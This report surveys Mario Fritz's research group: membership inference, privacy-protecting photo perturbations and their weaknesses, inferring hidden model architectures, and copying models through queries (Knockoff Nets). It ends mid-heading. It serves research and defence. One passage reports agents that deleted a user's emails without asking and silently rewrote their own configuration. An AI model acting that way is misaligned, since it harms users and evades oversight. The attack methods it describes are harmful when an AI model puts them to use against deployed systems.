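# Mario Fritz's group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics: adversarial machine learning, privacy and model stealing

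## What was Mario Fritz's group, and where is it now?

Mario Fritz is a computer scientist at the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Saarbrücken, Germany, where his group studies the security and privacy of machine learning. From 2011 to 2018 he led a group at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics (MPI-INF), also in Saarbrücken. There he and his doctoral students, mostly with the computer vision researcher Bernt Schiele, worked on photos that resist automatic recognition, what an outsider can learn or copy from a model through queries alone, and predicting where pedestrians will walk.

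According to his CISPA biography, Fritz studied at FAU Erlangen-Nuremberg, earned his PhD at TU Darmstadt, and was a postdoc at the International Computer Science Institute and UC Berkeley from 2008 to 2010. He came to MPI-INF as a senior researcher in 2011 and joined CISPA in 2018. Since 2019 he has also been a professor at Saarland University, a post the biography calls an honorary professorship.

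### The group inside Schiele's department

The Max Planck Institute for Informatics (MPI-INF) consists of departments, each under a director, and senior researchers lead groups within them. Its *Fourteenth Biennial Status Report*, which covers March 2017 to February 2019, lists Fritz's area as "Scalable Learning and Perception", within Schiele's computer vision department. The security work is listed under a separate heading, "Privacy and Security", with Fritz and Schiele as joint investigators. Credit for most of the papers from those years therefore goes first to the doctoral students who led the work, and then to both Fritz and Schiele.

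Three of those students are the most relevant to this report. Seong Joon Oh led the 2017 paper on protecting photos from recognition and the work on inferring how a hidden model was built, then joined the Korean company LINE Plus. Tribhuvanesh Orekondy led the work on copying models through their answers, and Apratim Bhattacharyya led the work on predicting pedestrians' movements. Fritz joined CISPA in July 2018 but kept supervising doctoral students at MPI-INF, so some papers from 2019 came from both institutes. The group's old web address at MPI-INF now opens Fritz's CISPA page.

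### Classifiers, access and perturbations

An image classifier is a function that takes a picture and returns one number for each possible class. A classifier for cats, dogs and foxes might return 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 for a photo of a cat. The numbers add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities, and the class with the largest number is the classifier's answer.

Someone has white-box access to the classifier if they know its structure and parameters, and black-box access if they can only send in pictures and read the three numbers. Each picture sent is called a query. Customers of most commercial models have only black-box access.

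White-box access makes the classifier easy to fool. The attacker computes, for every pixel, whether a little more or less brightness would lower the cat score, then moves each pixel a tiny step in that direction. The new photo is x + δ, where x is the original and δ, the adversarial perturbation, changes no pixel by more than a small limit, say 2 of the 255 brightness levels. A person sees the same cat, but the classifier may now return 0.10, 0.85 and 0.05 and label the photo "dog".

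An attacker cannot do this calculation on the target without its parameters. But a perturbation computed on one classifier often fools another (this is called transferability), so the attacker can compute a perturbation on their own model and try it on the black-box target.

### From recognition to security

The group worked on computer vision before it turned to privacy and attacks on models. In *Scalable learning and perception*, Fritz (2013) wrote that people handle 10,000 object categories with ease, while the vision systems of the day recognised 1,000 with moderate accuracy in constrained settings. Five years later, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics said the group studied privacy because machine learning could now extract private information from images and other data with high accuracy, and studied attacks because more and more applications relied on machine learning models.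 A vision group was well placed to study privacy, since it already built systems that recognise people in photos and could measure what a photo reveals.

The move to CISPA led Fritz to work regularly with security researchers, including Michael Backes and Yang Zhang, and to publish more at security conferences. Around 2018, his publication list still includes papers on removing objects from photos, surface reflectance and classifying steel under a microscope. From 2019 on, a growing share of the papers cover leaks from training data, fake images, phishing sites and medical data. Fritz has also continued to work with Schiele, and CISPA's list for 2026 includes a paper by both on certifying explanations of what happens inside a neural network. According to the Max Planck Institute for Informatics, Schiele's department still includes visual privacy and adversarial robustness among its topics.

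### Membership inference

The clearest example of the new direction is membership inference, finding out whether a given record was in a model's training data. If a hospital trained a model only on patients with a certain disease, knowing that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis.

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, had shown that black-box access is enough to infer whether a record was in a model's training data. Their attacker trains "shadow models", which imitate the target but have training data the attacker knows. The attacker uses them to learn how a model's outputs differ between records it was trained on and records it was not. The attack was demanding because it required several shadow models built like the target and usually data from the same source as the target's.

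Salem, Zhang and colleagues (2018) removed these requirements one at a time in *ML-Leaks*, a paper Fritz wrote with mostly CISPA colleagues that appeared at the security conference NDSS in 2019. Their first attacker trains a single shadow model on half of a dataset and holds back the other half. For every record, the attacker takes the shadow model's three highest output probabilities, labels them "member" or "non-member", and trains a small classifier on the result. To test a record, the attacker queries the target with it and feeds the target's three highest probabilities into that classifier.

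On CIFAR-100, a set of small photos in 100 classes, this attack reached a precision of 0.95 (95% of the records it identified as members were members) and a recall of 0.95 (it found 95% of the members). The older method, with 10 shadow models and 100 attack classifiers, scored 0.95 and 0.94. Random guessing would give a precision of 0.5, because half the test records were members.

The second attacker has no data resembling the target's. When Salem and colleagues trained a shadow model on newsgroup posts, the attack still reached 0.94 precision and 0.93 recall against the CIFAR-100 photo classifier. This works because the attack detects overconfidence on records the model was trained on, which looks much the same in text and in pictures. The third attacker trains no model and checks whether the target's highest probability, or a similar statistic, passes a threshold.

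Salem and colleagues' lasting result is that an attacker needs very little. The CIFAR-100 figures, including the 95%, are less alarming because they come from a badly overfitted network. It classified only 22% of unseen photos correctly, so it had memorised its training photos far more than it had learned from them, and the attack exploits memorisation. Salem and colleagues also showed that dropout, a standard remedy which randomly switches off connections during training, cut the attack to 0.61 precision and 0.60 recall and lowered the network's accuracy by one percentage point.

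*GAN-Leaks*, which the group published at the security conference CCS in 2020, extended the question to generative adversarial networks, models that produce new images or records instead of classifying existing ones. It presents a taxonomy of membership inference attacks on them. These networks require different attacks because a generator typically outputs samples but not the class probabilities that the attacks in *ML-Leaks* rely on.

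### The agenda at CISPA

Generators matter to the group because hospitals cannot share patient records freely. A generator trained on the records could supply artificial ones instead, provided it does not reproduce real ones. Fritz coordinates PriSyn, a project on this with funding from the German research ministry. Its stated aim is to produce representative synthetic health data "with strong privacy guarantees". Such a guarantee is usually differential privacy, which requires that adding or removing any one person's record change the distribution of the outputs only slightly.

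The largest commitment is ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, an EU-funded network of excellence that Fritz coordinates. The other main subject is language models. In 2023 the group co-authored a paper on indirect prompt injection, a way of compromising applications built on these models. Going by their titles, later papers on CISPA's list are about whether language models can separate instructions from data and how to keep their hidden instructions from being extracted. The group also continues to work on model stealing and membership inference. In 2026 Fritz and many others co-authored an article in *Science* on proportionality in evaluating AI risks.

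### What the group argues in 2026

Three recent papers go beyond attacks and defences and say how people should build or release AI systems.

In *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is the Solution*, Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) address a familiar problem, that making a model fairer, more private or more robust tends to make it less accurate or to undermine one of the other goals. They argue that each goal requires stability under a different change. A fair model's output should not change when a protected attribute such as age changes, a private model's output when one person's record is removed from the training data, and a robust model's output when the environment changes. Training for accuracy, however, encourages a model to use anything that helps it predict, and these requirements conflict when they are all applied to every correlation at once. The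 researchers propose identifying which correlations reflect causes and requiring stability only along the paths that should not affect the output.

They illustrate this with simulated hospital data, where a model predicts whether a patient will be readmitted within 30 days. Age affects the prediction through laboratory values, which is legitimate, and through the type of insurance, which they treat as unfair. A general fairness penalty weakened both paths and reduced accuracy considerably. Adding noise to all features also reduced accuracy, and an attacker could still recover the insurance type from the other features. A model that used the causal graph to drop insurance and other unsuitable features did best on fairness, privacy and explainability. This was almost inevitable, because they generated the data from that graph and then gave the graph to the winning method. They call the simulation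 a stylised proof of concept. Its more interesting result is that a method with only partial causal knowledge, trained across several hospitals, did better than the full causal model on a hospital neither had seen.

The strongest objection is that outside a simulation, the causal graph isn't known in advance. Binkyte and colleagues themselves cite Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), who showed that invariant risk minimisation, a method for finding stable relationships by comparing environments, fails when there are too few environments. They respond by calling for more varied data and benchmarks. They also concede that some conflicts are about values and that causal analysis won't resolve them, which makes their claim much weaker than the one in their title.

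In *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) discuss systems that keep producing new things without a fixed goal, such as agents that rewrite their own skills or search for scientific discoveries. Under a definition they borrow, the outputs of such a system must be novel, meaning that an observer who stops learning will always meet later outputs that are harder to predict, and learnable, meaning that an observer who keeps watching gets better at predicting them. A safety check done today may therefore reveal little about what the system will produce next year. They want oversight that adapts along with the system, limits on how far each output may depart from the last, continuous testing, and compulsory audits of capable systems.

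The first step of the argument is sound because the definition includes unpredictability, but it doesn't include harm. A program that invented new chess problems forever would be both novel and learnable without hurting anyone, and the authors accept that misalignment doesn't follow from those two conditions alone. Their real cases give the argument partial and uneven support. One agent, built on the OpenClaw software, deleted a user's emails after its memory management had discarded an instruction to ask first. That failure was serious, but it was caused by memory rather than novelty. Another agent scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the drift in its behaviour for two weeks. This case is much closer to what the authors fear.

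Critics of such caution argue that nobody can effectively constrain open-ended systems, and that trying would lose their benefits. Sheth and colleagues reply that they do not want development broadly constrained, only analysed in advance. But when they state their position, they write that the risks must be addressed "before further development", which is harder to defend than their reply.

In the third and most concrete paper, *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) ask when a laboratory should release a model that is good at finding security flaws, given that defenders and attackers will both use it. They argue that the order in which groups get access matters more than whether to deploy the model, which is what the safety frameworks of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are mainly for deciding.

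They model the release decision as a game in which the laboratory moves first. It can release the model to everyone, withhold it from everyone, or give it to defenders some weeks early. Defender and attacker then race over up to three software flaws in one-week rounds. The defender must find the flaw, then write, test and ship a patch, which users take about nine more weeks to install. The attacker must either find the flaw and write an exploit or work backwards from the shipped patch. Each step's chance of success in a given round depends on the model in use. Five experts simulated by GPT-5.1 estimated those probabilities from benchmark results.

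A step with success probability p takes 1/p rounds on average. Adding up the steps for a single flaw, and leaving aside the route through the patch, gives these times:

| Defender's model | Attacker's model | Rounds to ship a patch | Rounds to a working exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 34.7 | 39.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.2 | 11.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Mythos Preview | 10.2 | 7.1 |
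| Claude Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.2 | 11.7 |

The defender ends up about three weeks behind if both sides get the newest model at the same time, but ahead if it gets the model first. In the full game with two flaws, the best policy for Mythos Preview was a head start of 24 rounds, or 168 days, which lowered the attack frequency from 0.34 under immediate public release to 0.27. When the researchers varied the panel's estimates at random, some head start remained the best choice in 80% to 95% of runs, depending on the model. Anthropic's Project Glasswing similarly gave selected partners early access to Mythos Preview, which Mozilla used to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the public release.

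Landolt and colleagues attribute the attacker's advantage to the shorter list of steps. That cannot be the whole cause, because the defender is still ahead when both sides use GPT-4o. The lead changes because the panel judged that exploit writing improved more than sixfold between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, while patch writing improved less than fourfold. The 168-day figure is even less certain, because it depends on a cost of delay that Landolt and colleagues chose in the absence of public data, and it assumes that no rival laboratory releases an equally good model in the meantime.

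Landolt and colleagues also cite an older doubt about the whole approach. In 2005, Eric Rescorla found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software substantially better. If there are many flaws, using a head start to fix some of them leaves attackers plenty of others, and a game with at most three flaws cannot test this possibility.

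## Can a nearly invisible change to a photo stop a machine from recognising someone?

A nearly invisible change to a photo can stop a machine from recognising someone if the person who computes the change knows which recognition system the operator will use and how the operator will process the photo first. The change is much less reliable if the photo stays online while recognition systems improve.

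### Blurred and covered faces

The group first measured how well the usual ways of hiding someone's identity in a photo work. In *Faceless Person Recognition; Privacy Implications in Social Media*, Oh, Benenson and colleagues (2016) built a recogniser that used a person's body and surroundings as well as the head. They tested it on PIPA (People In Photo Albums), a set of about 40,000 Flickr photos of some 2,000 people. With around ten labelled photos per person from the same event, it named 91.5% of people correctly when their heads were visible and 80.9% when a black box covered their heads.

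When the labelled photos came from a different day, with different clothes and surroundings, the rate was 47.4% for visible heads. Blurring the heads reduced it to 23.5%, but retraining the recogniser's networks on blurred heads raised it to 28.8%, because a blurred head still contains information that a network can learn to use. Retraining made almost no difference against black boxes (14.0% before, 14.7% after), which leave only the body and the scene visible.

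Hiding a person's head in one photo was also less effective if their other photos showed it. When the recogniser could match people across an album, its recognition rate for a single covered head rose from 15% to 39%.

### GAMAN and vaccination

Black boxes also spoil the photo. Oh, Fritz and Schiele (2017), in *Adversarial Image Perturbation for Privacy Protection A Game Theory Perspective*, therefore tried adversarial image perturbations (AIPs). For a photo x of person y, they looked for the change δ that solves

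maximise L(f(x + δ), y) subject to ‖δ‖₂ ≤ 1000.

Here f is the recogniser and L is its loss, a number that grows as the recogniser does worse at naming y. The size ‖δ‖₂ is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the limit allows a typical change of about 2.6 of the 255 brightness levels. The paper equates the limit with changing 2% of pixels by one level, but that is far less than the formula permits. The algorithm repeatedly takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest.

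DeepFool, an existing method, looks for the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. Suppose a recogniser gives Anna, the person in the photo, a score of 9, Ben 6 and Clara 2. DeepFool alters the photo until it reaches the nearest decision boundary, where another person's score overtakes Anna's, and stops just past it, perhaps with Ben on 7.6 and Anna on 7.5. Any processing that shifts the scores slightly can then restore the right answer.

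Oh and colleagues' own method, GAMAN, maximises the gap between the highest-scoring wrong name and the right one. It runs for a fixed number of steps, up to 100 in their tests, and might end with Ben on 12 and Anna on 1. At each step it uses whichever wrong name scores highest, so it could switch to Clara if her score overtook Ben's.

The test used 4,820 cropped heads of 366 people from PIPA, and most of the analysis used GoogleNet, an image network of the time. DeepFool lost much of its effect when a perturbed image was simply resized to the photo's original dimensions and its values were rounded to whole brightness levels, as saving it to a file requires. DeepFool's changes had a norm of at most about 100, or roughly a quarter of a brightness level per value, so rounding could erase many of them.

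The remedy was "vaccination", which accounts for the processing the user expects when computing the perturbation. If n is a blur, the algorithm maximises L(f(n(x + δ)), y) instead, so the change has to work after blurring. When the processing is random, the algorithm averages the direction over five random samples at each step. A mixed version covers shifting, noise, blurring and cropping together. The table gives GoogleNet's recognition rates in per cent.

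| Photo | Resized and rounded only | Noise added | Blurred | Cropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unperturbed | 87.8 | 64.0 | 81.2 | 85.4 |
| DeepFool | 51.8 | 56.5 | 72.5 | 76.9 |
| GAMAN | 4.0 | 15.0 | 22.2 | 16.7 |
| GAMAN, vaccinated against blur | 0.4 | 8.6 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| GAMAN, mixed vaccination | 0.7 | 5.2 | 9.5 | 3.2 |

Before resizing and rounding, both DeepFool and GAMAN had reduced recognition to 0%. Vaccination against blur worked best against every kind of processing except noise, for which vaccination against noise did better (4.6%). Oh and colleagues suspected this was because noise adds fine detail while the other operations smooth the image.

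### The game between user and recogniser

The user has to choose a vaccination and the recogniser's operator has to choose how to process the photo, each without knowing the other's choice. Oh and colleagues modelled this as a two-player constant-sum game. The operator's payoff is the recognition rate and the user's is the failure rate, so the two always add up to 100%.

John von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a game, if the options are finite, has a best way of randomising between them. For the user this is the minimax strategy, which minimises the highest average rate the operator can achieve. Each side had six options but uses only two in the solution: the user randomises between the blur vaccination and the mixed one, and the operator between noise and blur.

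If the user always picks the blur vaccination, the operator adds noise and gets 8.6%. If the user always picks the mixed one, the operator blurs and gets 9.5%. The best fixed choice therefore guarantees 8.6%. Now let the user pick the blur vaccination with probability q and the mixed one otherwise. The operator's expected rates are

- with noise: 8.6q + 5.2(1 − q) = 5.2 + 3.4q
- with blur: 5.8q + 9.5(1 − q) = 9.5 − 3.7q

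The first rises with q and the second falls, so the higher of the two is lowest where they are equal, at 7.1q = 4.3, or q ≈ 0.61. Both rates are then about 7.3%. The operator's other four options reach only about 3% or less against this 61-to-39 mixture. The same calculation for the operator gives 52% noise and 48% blur.

Randomising thus gains the user only 1.3 percentage points, far less than vaccination itself. The gain also depends on the operator not knowing which vaccination the user applied. An operator who could tell from the photo would counter the blur vaccination with noise and the mixed one with blur, for an average recognition rate of about 9.0%. The user would then do better with the fixed choice.

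Oh and colleagues also computed selective perturbations, which block one recogniser and help another by raising the loss of the unwanted model and lowering that of the permitted one. In a test with GoogleNet as the unwanted recogniser and AlexNet, an older network, as the permitted one, GoogleNet's recognition rate was 8.7%. AlexNet's was 97.9%, up from 83.8% on clean photos, so the perturbation made people easier for it to recognise. With two unwanted and two permitted networks, the unwanted pair still averaged 17.7%. Doubling the limit on the perturbation's size reduced that to 3.8%.

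### What the guarantee assumes

The 7.3% is an average over photos. If each of a person's photos had an independent 7.3% chance of recognition, a machine would have a 78% chance of recognising the person in at least one of 20. Photos of one person aren't independent, so the true figure will differ, but a low recognition rate per photo is weak protection for someone who posts often.

The calculation also assumes that both sides know and use the same fixed model. A user with only black-box access would have to rely on changes designed against another model also working on the hidden one, perhaps helped by the group's later method for inferring a hidden model's architecture. The test used cropped heads, so it did not measure recognition from the body and surroundings, which had worked well in 2016.

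Most importantly, the user's list of countermeasures has to be complete. When Oh and colleagues left noise off the list, the user always picked the blur vaccination and expected a recognition rate of at most 5.8%, but the actual rate was 8.6%. That increase is small, but a recogniser retrained on perturbed photos could cause a much larger one, and the 2017 game excludes retraining. Oh and colleagues noted that including it would produce a game with continuous strategies and non-convex payoffs, which nobody knew how to solve in general.

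However, the game leaves out a drawback for the operator. Adding noise to every photo reduced recognition of *unperturbed* photos from 87.8% to 64.0%, a large loss in accuracy if few people perturb theirs.

### Fawkes and LowKey

In the 2017 setting, the operator has clean, labelled photos of someone and wants to identify that person in a perturbed one. With the best-known later tools, the user instead perturbs the photos that a company might collect as references, so that the company fails to recognise the user in a clean photo, such as one from a street camera.

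Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020) did this in *Fawkes* by "cloaking" each photo. The software picks a dissimilar person and changes the user's photo so that a face-recognition network's internal description of it resembles that of the other person, while limiting visible distortion. A model trained on cloaked photos learns the wrong features for the user. They reported a protection rate of over 95%, and 100% in tests on services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++. They warned that a company with many uncloaked photos of someone could defeat the tool.

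In *LowKey*, Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021) criticised the earlier commercial test of Fawkes for using a gallery of only 50 images. They tested Fawkes on a much larger collection and got very different results. Amazon's service still correctly identified 77.5% of Fawkes users, compared with 93.7% of people without protection. When people used the team's own tool, LowKey, Amazon's service identified 0.6% and Microsoft's 0.1%. LowKey computes its change on four networks at once and through face detection, alignment and blur, which is the same idea as vaccination.

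### The objection that photos cannot be updated

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues raised the most serious objection to these tools in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (2021). A user perturbs a photo once, but a company that has copied it can run any later recogniser on it, so the perturbation must work against models that don't exist yet.

They showed two ways for a company to get around this protection. It can run the public tool on other people's photos and train a recogniser to treat the clean and perturbed versions as the same person. Before this training, the recogniser failed on 55% to 77% of test photos of protected users, compared with 8% for unprotected users. Afterwards it did no worse on protected users than on anyone else. The company can also wait for a better recogniser. The updated Fawkes of April 2021 failed against MagFace, a recogniser published a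 month earlier, and LowKey failed against a version of OpenAI's CLIP model that the researchers had adapted to faces.

Ben Zhao, one of Fawkes's developers, had already answered some of this in August 2020. He told UChicago CS, the department's news site, that training on cloaked photos would corrupt a company's model because the company wouldn't know which photos were cloaked. The experiment above undermines that reply because the company can make its own pairs. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues also trained a detector that found perturbed photos with 99.8% precision and recall.

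Emily Wenger, who co-led Fawkes, defended it differently. The article *How to stop AI from recognizing your face in selfies*, reposted on Behance, recounts that some cloaked photos stopped fooling Microsoft's service in 2021, and that the team released an update that worked again. Wenger called this a cat-and-mouse arms race. But an update protects only new photos. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested a recogniser that failed completely when all of a user's photos were cloaked with the new version. When half were cloaked with the old version instead, its error rate was just 6%.

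Radiya-Dixit and colleagues concluded that people need legislation rather than cloaking. Wenger doubted that either would be enough on its own and wanted both, saying in an article on Capetowner (2020) that "no matter which approach you use, you lose". That is a reasonable case for using cloaking to make surveillance more expensive, but a much weaker one than the 95% figure suggests.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues exempted the 2017 paper from their argument because they classed it as evasion, where the operator commits to a recogniser and the person then adapts. This fits someone who walks past a camera in specially printed glasses, but a photo on a social network is already fixed when the operator chooses a recogniser, so their argument applies there too. Their own side experiment supports this, since perturbations they computed on four image classifiers from around 2015 fooled other classifiers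 of that period but hardly affected later ones.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have kept producing such tools, often with weak tests. *SoK* (2021), a survey of technology against face recognition, found that only 12 of 30 proposals had been tested on a real-world system. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) found a more basic problem with how photos are prepared for these tests. Deployed systems detect a face, rotate and scale it so that the eyes, nose and mouth are in standard positions, and crop it. Of thirteen tools published between 2021 and 2026, only one, from 2021, was tested on photos prepared this way. Most of the other tests shrank the whole photo or cropped a box around the face.

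They measured how often a protected photo no longer matched a clean one of the same person, with thresholds that let 1% of pairs of different people match. A standard perturbation spread evenly over the photo succeeded 54.8% of the time when they shrank the whole photo and 24.4% when they aligned the face. On three newer recognisers, aligning the face instead of shrinking the photo reduced its success from 40.9% to 1.9%. Their own method, which concentrates the change on the face, lost little on the older recognisers but fell from 75.5% to 35.1% on the newer ones.

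The main cause was resampling, as with DeepFool in 2017. Moving the grid of sampled points by half an output pixel reduced the standard perturbation's success rate by up to 55.5 percentage points. Parlayıcı and colleagues used a familiar remedy, computing the perturbations through the alignment step. This raised success on the newer recognisers to 47.3% for the standard method and 83.9% for their own. Success on the commercial service Face++ also rose, by 27 and 43 points respectively.

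These results make the tools look more effective against current recognisers than a realistic test of the published versions would, and they don't answer the objection about future ones. FaceCloak doesn't answer it either. *Personalized Face Privacy Protection From a Single Image* (2026) compares this tool with 29 others on ten recognition models. FaceCloak needs only one photo of a person to compute a mask that works on all their photos, but anyone who obtained the same photo with and without the mask could probably subtract one from the other to recover the mask, then remove it from the rest. Fawkes computes a different cloak for each photo partly to prevent this.

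Tribhuvanesh Orekondy, working with Schiele and Fritz, instead developed the Visual Privacy Advisor (2017), which predicts what private information a photo reveals and warns users according to their own preferences. Their 2018 system finds private details, including faces, names and number plates, and blacks them out. Redaction is visible and can leave other clues to a person's identity, but no future recogniser can recover the deleted pixels.

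## What can an outsider learn or copy from a model by querying it?

An outsider who can only query a model can often work out some of how it was built, and can train a copy that does the same job almost as well. Success depends on how much detail the model returns with each answer, and on how closely the outsider's own models and data resemble the hidden model and its training data.

The 2017 photo protection method required the user to know the recogniser. This gave the group a practical reason to study what queries reveal about a black-box model, in addition to the fact that companies keep such details secret.

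### Inferring a model's attributes

Oh, Augustin and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks*, treated learning about a model from its outputs as an ordinary classification problem in which the examples are models instead of pictures. They trained thousands of classifiers themselves, so they knew how each one was made. They then trained a metamodel, a classifier that predicts another model's attributes from its outputs.

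Their classifiers read handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, because such a network takes only about five minutes to train. All of them had the same basic layout: convolutional layers, which detect local patterns, then fully connected layers, which combine them. Twelve attributes varied:

- Eight concerned the architecture: the number of convolutional layers, the number of fully connected layers, the filter size, the activation function, the number of parameters, and whether the model used dropout, max-pooling (which shrinks an image by keeping the largest value in each small block) or an ensemble of several networks.
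- Two concerned training: the optimisation algorithm and the batch size.
- Two concerned the data: how much of MNIST the model had learned from, and which part (all of it, one of two halves or one of four quarters).

The settings allowed 18,144 combinations, each with 1,000 possible random seeds. Oh and colleagues sampled and trained 10,000 of these models, which took 40 days of GPU time, and discarded those below 98% accuracy, leaving 8,582. Grouping networks that differed only in their seed into ensembles brought the total to 11,282. They trained the metamodel on 5,000 of these and used another 1,000 as black boxes to test it.

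The simplest metamodel, kennen-o, sends every classifier the same 100 ordinary digit images. Each image returns ten probabilities, so the metamodel receives 1,000 numbers, which it turns into 12 predictions. Training looks for the parameters θ that solve

minimise E_f [ Σₐ L( mₐ(f(x₁), …, f(x₁₀₀); θ), yₐ ) ].

Here f is a classifier with known attributes and f(x₁) is its output for the first image. The metamodel's prediction for attribute a is mₐ, the true value is yₐ, and L is again the loss. Training sums the loss over the 12 attributes and averages it over the classifiers (E_f).

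The second method, kennen-i, uses a single crafted image for each attribute and no separate metamodel. For max-pooling, Oh and colleagues adjusted an image's pixels until digit classifiers with max-pooling tended to label it "1" and those without it "0". The target's label for that image then indicates whether it uses max-pooling. The images look unnatural, so an operator might notice them. The third method, kennen-io, optimises 100 images and the metamodel together. Crafting images requires white-box access to the training classifiers, which the attacker has, but only black-box access to the target.

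The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the attributes and the average over all 12.

| Method | What the black box returns | Max-pooling | Optimisation algorithm | Part of the data | Average of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 50.0 | 33.3 | 14.3 | 34.9 |
| kennen-o | Probability of every digit | 94.9 | 71.8 | 90.0 | 73.4 |
| kennen-o | Digits ranked by likelihood | 90.8 | 65.3 | 86.6 | 69.7 |
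| kennen-o | Least likely digit | 73.6 | 53.6 | 51.4 | 54.4 |
| kennen-o | Most likely digit | 58.8 | 36.1 | 30.7 | 39.5 |
| kennen-i | Most likely digit | 94.8 | 45.7 | 29.3 | 52.7 |
| kennen-io | Score for every digit | 99.5 | 79.3 | 95.6 | 80.1 |

The training-data result is the most troubling because it amounts to a coarse form of membership inference. Other attributes were harder to infer, such as whether the model was an ensemble, where kennen-o did barely better than chance (54.0% against 50%).

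With only the top label, kennen-o's accuracy falls to 39.5%, close to chance. All the classifiers are at least 98% accurate, so they nearly always return the same label on ordinary digits and differ in the probabilities they assign to the wrong digits. But kennen-i, which uses crafted images, reached 52.7% with one top label per attribute, so hiding the probabilities protects a model less than kennen-o's result suggests.

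### Unfamiliar models

In those tests the black boxes came from the same pool as the classifiers the metamodel had learned from. An attacker can't count on that, so Oh and colleagues also trained metamodels on one kind of classifier and tested them on another. They measured how much of the advantage over chance remained:

(accuracy on unfamiliar models − chance) / (accuracy on familiar models − chance).

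The score is the share of the usual gain over chance that remains, so if chance is 35% and the usual accuracy is 80%, a score of 70% means an accuracy of 66.5%. When trained on networks with two or three layers of each type and tested on networks with four, kennen-io scored 80.7%. Its lowest score was 70.0%, when the test networks used an optimisation algorithm and a batch size that did not appear in its training networks.

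This is encouraging for an attacker, but the tests were fairly easy. The score leaves out the attributes that changed, because a metamodel cannot predict a value that was missing from its training data. Every network also still had the same basic layout.

### The ImageNet test

Oh and colleagues then tried kennen-o on 19 public networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photos in 1,000 classes. The networks belonged to five families: SqueezeNet, VGG, VGG with batch normalisation, ResNet and DenseNet. In each round they held back one network per family and trained the metamodel on the other 14. The metamodel identified a held-back network's family 90.4% of the time with 100 queries and 94.8% with 1,000, against 20% by chance. These figures are averages over 100 rounds, but the rounds reused the same 19 networks, so the results are less certain than 100 independent rounds would make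 them.

Next they used the predicted family to attack the black box. They computed perturbations with GAMAN on other networks and counted how often the target misclassified the perturbed photos:

| What the attacker knows | Misclassified (%) |
|---|---|
| The exact network | 100.0 |
| The true family | 86.2 |
| The family predicted by kennen-o | 85.7 |
| Neither | 82.2 |

The metamodel's prediction of a model's family is nearly as useful to an attacker as knowing the true family, but even knowing the true family closes only about a fifth of the gap between black-box and white-box attacks.

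Even the gain of 3.5 percentage points is uncertain. The transfer experiments used 100 photos, so a single rate near 84% has a standard error of about 3.7 points. Comparing two attacks on the same photos is more precise, but each family had only two to five networks. The gain also varied between families. Knowing the family raised misclassification by 12 points for ResNet and 10 for DenseNet, but by only 2 or 3 for the two VGG families. It lowered misclassification by 6 points for SqueezeNet, probably because the attacker had only one other SqueezeNet. The experiment supports little more than a benefit against some families when the attacker has several other networks from the target's family.

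### Knockoff Nets

In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) argued that discovering a model's architecture is a separate problem from copying what it does. Many attackers would not need the architecture. For example, someone who wants a working bird classifier has no reason to care how many layers the original has.

Their attacker sends the victim many pictures, records the probabilities it returns, and trains another network, the knockoff, to return the same ones. The attacker doesn't know the victim's training data or even what its output classes mean. The four victims were ResNet-34 networks. The table shows the knockoffs' accuracy in per cent after 60,000 queries with ImageNet pictures, with the share of the victim's accuracy in brackets.

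| Victim's task | Victim | Knockoff, random queries | Knockoff, adaptive queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 kinds of object | 78.8 | 75.4 (0.96) | 76.2 (0.97) |
| 200 bird species | 76.5 | 68.0 (0.89) | 69.7 (0.91) |
| 67 indoor scenes | 74.9 | 66.5 (0.89) | 69.9 (0.93) |
| 5 grades of diabetic eye disease | 58.1 | 47.7 (0.82) | 44.6 (0.77) |

The bird result is remarkable because only about 1% of the species were among the ImageNet classes. When a bird classifier is given a picture of a dog, its 200 probabilities still depend on colours, shapes and textures, so the knockoff can learn from them even though the answer is useless as a label. The knockoff also starts from a network trained on ImageNet, so it has general visual features before the first query. The eye-disease result is weaker than it looks, because guessing would score 20% on that test and the random-query knockoff kept only about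 73% of the victim's advantage over guessing.

The adaptive attacker learns to favour pictures that the victim classifies confidently, that produce varied answers, and on which the knockoff's output still differs from the victim's. The results include the drop for eye disease, although Orekondy and colleagues described the improvement as consistent. The method helped far more when the attacker's collection contained the victim's training images. The bird knockoff then reached 68.3% with 10,000 queries instead of 60,000.

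Returning less information did little to prevent copying. On the 256-object task, a knockoff trained on top labels alone kept 0.76 to 0.84 of the original's accuracy, and one trained on probabilities rounded to two decimals kept 0.99. The architecture mattered little as long as the knockoff was large enough. ResNet-34 and VGG-16 copied each other about equally well, while the older and simpler AlexNet did worst.

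Orekondy and colleagues also copied a commercial service that describes faces, for about $30 in query fees. The knockoffs reached 76% to 82% of the service's accuracy. This attacker's task was easier because they had face photos to send and knew what the outputs meant. The test labels came from the service, after manual screening, so the comparison measures agreement with the service more than accuracy in describing faces.

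### The critique by Atli and colleagues

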